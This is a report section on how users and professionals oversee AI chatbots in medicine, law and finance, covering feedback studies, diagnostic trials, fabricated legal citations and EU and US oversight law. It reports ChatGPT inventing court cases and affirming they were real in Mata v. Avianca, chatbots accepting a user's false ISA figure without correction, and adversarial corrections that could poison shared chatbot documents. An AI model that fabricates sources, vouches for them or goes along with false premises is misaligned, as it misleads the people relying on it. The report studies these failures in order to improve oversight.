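### Letting users explain the error

A thumbs-down on the losartan answer could mean that the dose was wrong, that the reply was too long or that the patient disliked being sent to a doctor. Researchers have long looked for ways to let users explain what was wrong. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed that a program should explain its prediction to the user, who would then correct the explanation.

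Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the idea with a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball into folders. It calculated

Pr(folder | message) ∝ Pr(folder) × Π Pr(word | folder)

where the product runs over the words in the message. The program showed users which words had influenced each decision and by how much. They could add or remove words, or drag a bar to make a word count for more, and the predictions changed at once.

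Forty people used this version for 30 minutes, and another 37 could only put messages in the right folder. The program's accuracy, measured by F1 score (from 0 to 1), rose by 0.0034 per action in the first group and 0.0016 in the second, ending at 0.85 and 0.77. People who saw the explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked.

The advantage depended on how many words the program used. It normally started with the ten most informative. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the sorted messages, the people who could only sort scored higher, 0.94 compared with 0.87. They had sorted an average of 182 messages each, while the others had sorted 47.

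The technique does not carry over to language models. The sorting program's explanation listed everything behind a prediction, so editing the explanation also edited the program. A language model has no entry for losartan that a user could change, and its written explanation may not reflect how it produced the answer. The principles are easier to apply to text supplied to the model, such as saved notes and retrieved documents. Users and staff can read and edit this text, see the effect on the next answer and undo the change. The 2015 paper's principles included making changes reversible and always honouring the user's feedback. The second is reasonable for one person's email but unsafe for a chatbot that many patients share.

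In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues list other ways for people to explain their judgements to a system, such as ranking symptoms by their importance in a diagnosis. People can also give chatbots reasons in ordinary language, but the paper treats building those reasons into a system's memory and training as an unsolved problem.

Recent work trains models on the edits users already make. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that an edited answer gives the model a text to imitate, shows that the user prefers it to the original, and indicates by the amount of editing how poor the original was. Before this training, their model's summaries needed edits amounting to 0.95 of their length. Imitation reduced this to 0.54, and combining imitation with preferences reduced it to 0.21. When the training edits fixed only some of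 the faults, imitation alone barely helped.

These tests used other language models in place of human users, and their preferences were about style, such as bullet points or emojis. The theory also assumes that edits tend to move answers towards the best one, which fails if a patient changes a correct dose of 100 mg to 150 mg. The amount of editing is also a bad measure of danger. Correcting the dose in a 50-word answer changes one word, or 0.02 of the total, so the dangerous original would score as almost perfect.

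*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses complaints instead of edits. For each token of the original answer, it calculates

log Pr(token | question, complaint) − log Pr(token | question)

with the preceding tokens given in both terms. A negative result means that the token looks less likely once the model has seen the complaint, and training makes the model less likely to write it. In the paper's example, a user asks for "YES or NO" and complains on getting "YES, water is wet". The complaint is justified there. If a user wrongly objected to the 100 mg limit and the model deferred, the same calculation would train it away from the right dose.

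*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that using the content of users' complaints in training helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

### What radiologists ask of a feedback tool

Professionals can often say exactly what is wrong if the tool lets them. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about systems that mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. These systems are not chatbots, but their users face a similar problem of reporting errors during a busy day.

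The radiologists considered feedback essential. They wanted to mark a finding as right or wrong, show where the error was and add a short comment if they wished. They were especially bothered when the system kept making the same mistake, such as reading a nipple shadow or a heart-monitor lead as disease.

The AI experts wanted feedback to include the type of error and its likely cause, which are more useful for improving a model than a rating of "right" or "wrong". But they warned that clinicians would ignore a tool that took effort to use. One pointed out that an extra click becomes 100 for a doctor who repeats the task 100 times.

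Marking the spot on the image is a good compromise because one action reports the error and locates it. A chatbot could let a pharmacist select "150 mg" and choose "wrong dose" or "wrong patient group" from a short list. The study didn't test such a tool, so it can't show whether clinicians would use one or whether their reports would improve a system. The radiologists could also recognise a nipple shadow immediately, but most patients can't recognise a wrong dose.

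### Why corrections need review

A mistaken note can mislead one patient if it is saved in that patient's memory, or everyone who asks if it is saved in a shared document. One of Pyae's respondents saw "a risk of misinformation if chatbot learns directly from users". Some of that misinformation would be deliberate, since Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. For example, someone selling a supplement might report that warnings about it are out of date.

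Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem. Judging by Huang's logged conversations, if a chatbot were right 95% of the time, about 91% of the answers users disputed would be right. A hospital that automatically accepted 100 objections would fix about nine wrong answers and make about 91 right answers wrong. People who submit a correction with a source are likely to be right more often, but a correction can cite a genuine source and still be wrong, as with the British paragraph on heart failure.

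Waiting until several users report the same error does not reliably filter out wrong corrections. Ten patients who have all read that paragraph count as one piece of evidence, much like the copies in Li and colleagues' experiment. Dix and colleagues suggest giving more weight to users with more expertise, which requires the deployer to know who the users are. They also describe "skeptical learning", in which software responds to a doubtful correction by showing the user a similar case that seems to contradict it and asking them to explain the difference. A patient who reported that the limit was 150 mg could then see the 100 mg limit for high blood pressure and realise that the two figures apply to different diagnoses.

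A regulated deployer such as a hospital or bank has the most reason to insist on reviewing corrections, because it is responsible for what its chatbot tells every patient or customer and may be legally required to monitor the chatbot. Its reviewers can check a correction against the current product information, decide which patients it applies to, look for other copies of the error, and keep the old text in case the correction is wrong.

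Until a correction has been reviewed, other patients may get the same wrong answer. In the meantime, the deployer could have the chatbot refer questions about the disputed dose to a pharmacist. If the correction turned out to be false, patients would be inconvenienced but wouldn't be given a wrong dose. Safety warnings should stay in place during a review, or anyone could switch off the warning about losartan in pregnancy by disputing it.

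Even a correct report can lead to a bad edit. The man is right that his limit is 100 mg, but if a British hospital's reviewer replaced 150 mg with 100 mg everywhere, the chatbot would be wrong for patients with heart failure. The document needs to list both limits, each with its diagnosis, and the chatbot needs to ask which diagnosis the patient has.

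## Evidence from medicine, law and finance

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge trivia, puzzles or a stranger's conversation. Researchers have also tested people on tasks from medicine, law and finance, such as deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance. The medical studies are the most useful for seeing how much catching errors depends on what the user already knows, because they include both lay and professional users.

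### Patients who ask a chatbot what is wrong

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 41% of US adults who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision with 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024.

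Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, one of them about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups had to consult a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

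When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

The models did less well at choosing a response, getting 56.3% right on their own. People who used them got less than 44.2% right, about the same as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

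A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. About 26 points of the gap therefore arose because the chatbot never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 more because the chatbot mentioned one but the user left it out of the final answer.

The first loss was partly due to users telling the chatbot too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user supplied more later. The man with the losartan tablets likewise asks about a maximum dose without giving his diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap" and points out that tests with ready-made cases skip the stage where patients work out what to report.

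The second loss is a failure of oversight, because the conditions users listed were hardly more accurate than a random pick from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, an improvement of 4.7 percentage points.

A few users managed the chatbot well. Some steered it away from a mistake, and one held back a symptom to test its suggestions later. But users could not detect some errors from their own conversations. For example, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

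The participants were acting, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully. The models are also old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with human participants and current models. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results on each scenario did not predict how well people had done on it.

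Newer evidence mostly concerns the chatbot alone. *CARE-Bench* reports a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could safely have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to how researchers set up the test. These scores are for a model that reads a prepared case. Even a model that knows more medicine could fail a patient who leaves out a symptom if the model doesn't ask about it.

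### The same explanation, read by a patient and by a doctor

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both lay people and doctors. In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background each judged 12 photographs as showing either a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They were helped by an image-recognition model, whose predictions were right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images.

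When the prediction was right, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with the written explanation and by 8.6 with the prediction alone. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and by 14.6 without it. Because most predictions were right, the written explanation still produced the larger overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8. On these figures, it would do worse than the prediction alone only if predictions were right less than about 58% of the time. The experiment with the imaginary chatbot Theta gave almost the same threshold for adding an explanation to sources. However, these averages count all errors equally, even though mistaking a melanoma for a mole can be fatal.

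The second experiment, published with the first in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students given the same task were noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. Xu concluded that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner", according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

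The doctors' steadiness is weaker evidence than it seems, because without AI their first choice of disease was right in only 11.5% of cases, which left few right answers for wrong advice to change. The comparison with the students is more convincing because both groups saw the same photographs. Even the doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

Less experienced users may also gain the most when the chatbot is right. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a chatbot named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. A medical school that kept chatbots away from its students would protect them from the chatbots' errors but would also lose this benefit.

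### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether doctors catch a chatbot's errors. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

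Doctors offered sound chatbot recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. About 70% of each group consulted the chatbot. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, averaged over six cases, only three of which contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each affected case.

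Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune. It is unclear whether the training helped at all, because there was no untrained group to compare them with.

Citations can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers dermatology questions with passages from guidelines and a textbook. It used Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 exam questions alone. They then saw the system's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

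With the system's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 did better. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But the system gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 cases, and the doctors ended up right in 31 of those, leaving about two thirds of its errors uncorrected.

The errors the doctors missed were mostly ones that a source seemed to support. When a doctor had the right answer and the system had a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

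These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources after seeing the answer. A doctor who already found the answer persuasive may have rated the source more generously as a result. The researchers also hid the titles of the sources and asked participants not to look anything up. A doctor at work could see the titles and look things up, if there was time.

### How far experience protects

Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a simulated AI tool. The tool's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the tool's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For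 very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The tool suggested a category but did not converse, so a chatbot's effect could be smaller or larger.

Specialists may have less to gain from a chatbot. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a chatbot's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' results. Biased output removed much of the benefit. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors of middle or senior rank diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing a chatbot's output. The benefit did not differ significantly with seniority (*p* = 0.10), but the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and it included no junior doctors.

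Like Bean and colleagues' participants, doctors can fail to use a chatbot's knowledge. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A doctor working with a chatbot therefore won't necessarily do better than either would alone.

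### Trust feedback for professionals

Some trust feedback that did little for the public seems to work better for doctors. In a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average rating from three models from different families.

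The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave real information about each case, unlike the random labels in Warren and colleagues' experiment. A doctor who sees a red light can also work through the case unaided, which few patients could do. The trial tested the two signals together, so either could have caused the improvement. The average also doesn't show whether doctors became more selective or just more doubtful of everything.

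The format of an explanation seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short text and a scan. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms.

| What the radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with no help | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
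|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% (first on the list) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. Still, it did not increase agreement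 with wrong answers, whereas written explanations did among lay people.

The list of five produced the worst results, which is surprising because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. A long list may have given the impression that the model had already ruled out other diagnoses.

Earlier research on clinicians and explanations dealt with predictive tools, which estimate the chance of a disease rather than hold a conversation. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten such studies, all published by March 2023. In five, explanations increased trust; in three, they made no difference; and in two, the effect varied with the explanation. The review measured trust, so it can't establish whether clinicians relied on the right predictions. In one of the ten studies, however, explanations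 made practitioners who prescribe chemotherapy more inclined to accept a recommendation but did not help them identify the wrong ones.

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, showed 121 clinicians photographs of sore throats. For the first four patients, the clinicians had the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms, and for the next four they had a mock-up of an AI tool. They were more accurate with the AI and relied on it more, agreeing with it more often, yet they trusted it less than the checklist and sent more patients for a swab test. The mock-up was always right, so the experiment couldn't test whether clinicians would catch an error, though a swab test would have revealed one.

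### When the AI checks the doctor

In all of these trials, the AI proposed an answer and the doctor had to find what was wrong with it. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, the AI checked the clinicians' work instead. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool based on GPT-4o that ran in the background while clinicians filled in the patient's record. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians had to look at red alerts before going on, but they still made every decision.

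The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. The reviewers saw only the records, so some of the improvement may come from fuller notes. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the research.

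Under this arrangement, if the tool misses a problem, the clinician is left with their own decision, as they would have been without it. If it raises a false alarm, the clinician has to reject a criticism of work they have just done, which is easier than spotting a flaw in someone else's. However, clinicians may become less careful because they expect a warning, or stop reading the warnings because too many are false. The arrangement also requires a user who can produce the first draft. A patient could ask a chatbot to check his plan to take 150 mg of losartan, but he would have no medical judgement of his own to rely on.

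### Invented cases in court

A lawyer who cites a court decision is supposed to have read it. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats a lawyer's signature on a filing as a statement that, to the best of their knowledge and after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are sound. The basic check is to look up the citation in a legal database, confirm that the case exists, and read the decision to see whether the court ruled as the filing claims.

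In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing several cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Tran's experiment also suggests that this kind of check is unreliable, since a small model asked the same question again nearly always repeated its error.

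People continued to submit invented material to courts after the fine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and has kept growing. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. It does show that a professional duty backed by penalties does not make everyone check.

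Many of the entries concern people who represent themselves. Checking citations is harder for them because they may not subscribe to a legal database or know how to read a citation. Having a lawyer doesn't always solve the problem. In one of two English cases that the High Court dealt with together in June 2025 under the name *Ayinde*, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist.

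Legal publishers sell research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. In the paper *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three of these tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, in 2024 with about 200 questions. The tools gave a false answer or cited a source that did not support the answer between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Some questions included false premises to make them difficult, and the products have changed since, so the figures are best read as a comparison between methods. Retrieval reduced errors considerably, but enough remained that a lawyer would still have to read each case.

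A chatbot that retrieves its sources is more likely to cite a real case that doesn't support the argument than to invent one, and a lawyer can catch this error only by reading the judgment. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors were weakest at the equivalent task of telling a passage that proved the answer from one that was only on the right topic.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports an experiment that assessed the finished work of 127 law students on realistic legal assignments. Students who used a tool connected to legal sources produced about as many invented references as students who worked without AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview produced more. Both tools improved the quality of much of the work. For professional users, the choice of tool may therefore do as much to prevent errors as an instruction to check the answers.

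### Advice about money

In finance, some tests cover only the chatbots' answers. The British consumer group Which? put 40 everyday questions to six AI tools in 2025. One question was about how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed this out. Someone who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

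In that example the customer makes the first mistake and the chatbot builds on it. The customer can't provide oversight here, because he would check the answer against his own false belief and find that they agree. He could find the correct figure on a government website in a minute, but only if he had a reason to look.

Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, studied how people respond to advice on questions with no single right answer. They had 64 people discuss investments with chatbots that first asked about their preferences and then advised on which assets suited them. When a chatbot misunderstood someone's preferences, it could steer them towards unsuitable assets. Participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They were more satisfied with an outgoing chatbot than with a more reserved one, even though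 the outgoing one gave worse advice.

This was a laboratory study with no real savings at stake, and people might be more careful with their own money. But being careful would not necessarily have helped them notice an unsuitable investment. To do that, a customer has to understand both the investment and their own tolerance for loss, and most people want an adviser to explain those things.

Staff at a bank or an insurer have the documents and training to check a chatbot's answers, so their situation is closer to that of the doctors Chanda and colleagues studied. Sánchez's test on invented finance and insurance files suggests that staff can't rely on the chatbot to show them which answers to check, because the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. That test had no human users. A trial like the one in Pakistan, with errors planted in advice to loan officers or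 benefits advisers, would show how many errors they catch.

### What makes errors easier to catch

Medicine, law and finance differ in whether a user can look up the right answer, how soon a mistake becomes visible, and who is harmed by it. Each field also varies widely within itself.

| | Can the user look up the answer? | How soon does an error show? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | A dose, yes. A diagnosis often needs an examination or a test. | Within hours for some overdoses, after years for a missed cancer | The patient, above all |
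| **Law** | Whether a case exists, yes. Whether it supports the argument takes skill. | Often within weeks, once the other side reads the filing | The client, and the lawyer if a court imposes a penalty |
| **Finance** | A tax allowance, yes. Whether an investment will do well, no. | Months later for a tax error, decades later for a pension | The customer, who may have no route to compensation |

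Lawyers have missed hundreds of invented court cases, although these should be the easiest of these errors for a user to catch. Checking a case takes minutes and gives a definite result, and lawyers are trained to do it and may be fined if they don't. Courts found out about the invented cases largely because opposing lawyers are paid to look for weaknesses and judges can look up the cases too.

A patient at home has no opposing party to check a chatbot's answer, and he may take the wrong dose, or stay in bed with a headache that needed an ambulance, before anyone else reads it. The Penda tool gave clinicians a second check. A pharmacist can do the same for patients, but only for those who need something from the pharmacy.

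Whether users learn also depends on how quickly feedback exposes a mistake. A lawyer who soon finds out that a chatbot's citation is false will probably check the next one. Most headaches pass whatever the patient does, so someone who followed bad advice will usually feel fine and conclude that the chatbot was right. A saver who put a pension into one risky fund on a chatbot's advice may see it rise for ten years, and recommend the chatbot to friends, before learning how risky the fund was.

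## What the law requires and whether checking by users meets it

A saver cannot be the only safeguard against a chatbot's mistake, because he may not learn of it for ten years. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly placed the duty of oversight on companies, public bodies and professionals, but their rules leave gaps. Several of these gaps affect a man who asks a general-purpose chatbot about losartan.

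### Which chatbots are high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as judging a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding who may receive public benefits, or sorting emergency patients by urgency.

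Either way, a system's risk class depends on what the provider intends it for. Regulators will look for that intention in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*. The same language model can therefore be high-risk in one product and not in another. In the table below, the two examples about a benefits officer come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding. The other examples are this report's interpretation of the Act.

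| What the chatbot does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a benefits officer's legal questions about one person's application | Yes | The answers influence the decision |
| Gives the officer facts from the file, such as the applicant's age | No, under an exemption | The task is narrow, and the officer must review the facts |
| Judges whether a loan applicant is creditworthy | Yes | Annex III lists this use |
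| Explains a bank's fees or suggests investments | Usually no | Annex III doesn't list these uses |
| Helps a judge research the law for a case | Yes | Annex III lists this use |
| Helps a lawyer research the law for a case | Usually no | The list covers courts but not law firms |
| Tells patients what dose to take, as its advertised purpose | Probably yes | It is likely to be a medical device that needs outside assessment |
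| Answers questions on any subject, including losartan | Usually no | Its provider does not present it as a medical product |

A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class by telling someone to review its output, because the European Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with the class. Human review counts only as evidence that the system does a narrow or preparatory job. For example, software that transcribes and summarises a benefits interview is exempt if the officer was present and can check the summary. The officer can compare the summary with their memory of the interview, but a patient who reads "150 mg" in a chatbot's answer has no similar memory to check it against.

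A benefits office that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's heavy duties, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. A man who uses a chatbot at home has no duties under the EU AI Act, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. But the high-risk rules don't protect him unless the chatbot's provider intended it for a medical purpose.

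### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that counts as a high-risk medical device and appoints a pharmacist to oversee it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that she can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Ability in Article 14 | What it could mean for the pharmacist |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it mixes up dose limits when it lacks the diagnosis |
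| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | She works out the limit herself before reading the chatbot's answer |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "90%" refers to the answer or to its match with a source |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | She replaces 150 mg with 100 mg |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | She switches off all answers about doses |

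The requirement to be aware of automation bias is modest, because it is easier to be aware of a bias than to resist it. Even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when the chatbot's advice contained errors.

Other articles give the pharmacist some of what she needs. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the measures for overseeing it. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing performance data after the sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should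 plan this monitoring.

Article 86 lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain the decision's main elements and what part a high-risk system from Annex III played in it. This would help a person who lost a benefit, but not the man with the tablets, because nobody has made a decision about him.

Only Article 50 clearly applies to his chatbot. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This disclosure doesn't help him judge whether 150 mg is right.

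Article 14 is about "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and under Article 26 the deployer assigns them. A member of the public who types in a question has not been assigned oversight, trained for it or given authority over the system. The amended Article 4 also leaves out customers. It requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI on their behalf, but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

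A provider would therefore struggle to meet Article 14 by adding a confidence label and treating its customers as the overseers. The label could still count towards compliance if it helped the pharmacist do her job. No court has had to decide this, because the article does not apply yet.

### When the rules apply

The European Union postponed the main high-risk rules, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the hospital's chatbot. Articles 72 and 86 are outside the parts of the Act named in the delay, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before the classification rules apply. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI was not delayed and has generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into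 Force*.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems. That standard covers quality management and does not set out how well an overseer must perform.

Two further provisions could weaken the protection. A provider that put a type of system on the market before the new date can keep selling that type without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Companies replace the models behind chatbots so often that few products may qualify for long. The Commission can also limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for regulated products where the law on those products gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

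### Automated decisions and refused credit

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank may make such a decision if a contract with the customer requires it or the customer explicitly consents, but the customer can then demand that a person intervene, and can also give their own view and contest the decision.

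A bank can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. European data protection authorities likewise expect a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In this report's terms, the test is reliance on the software rather than the presence of a person.

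US law focuses on explanations. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and there is no exception for complicated models. In effect, the law requires explanations to be faithful. A lender that had a language model write a plausible justification after the decision would break the rule if the text left out the real reason.

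Refused credit is also a case where lay people can catch errors well. An applicant who reads that the bank refused a loan because of low income knows what he earns and will notice if the bank's figure is wrong. He can do this because the law requires the lender to give its reasons, and because they concern his own life. Someone who reads a maximum dose has no legal right to the reasons for it and cannot check it against what he knows about his own life.

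### The US exemption for professionals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has to distinguish between professional and lay users, because Congress wrote the distinction into law in 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains them:

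1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

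One example in the guidance, close to the losartan question, is software that recommends to a professional how to use a prescription drug for the disease in the patient's record, in line with the drug's current label. A tool that gave a pharmacist the 100 mg losartan limit for high blood pressure would therefore not be a device if it also met the fourth criterion, but it would be one if it gave the same recommendation to the patient. A device does not always need approval, because FDA often chooses not to enforce its requirements for low-risk software that patients use.

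FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how well it performed, so that a professional can review the basis for the software's recommendations. The output should also point out missing patient information, which would presumably include a missing diagnosis. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. FDA also gives automation bias as a reason, saying it can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no alert appeared.

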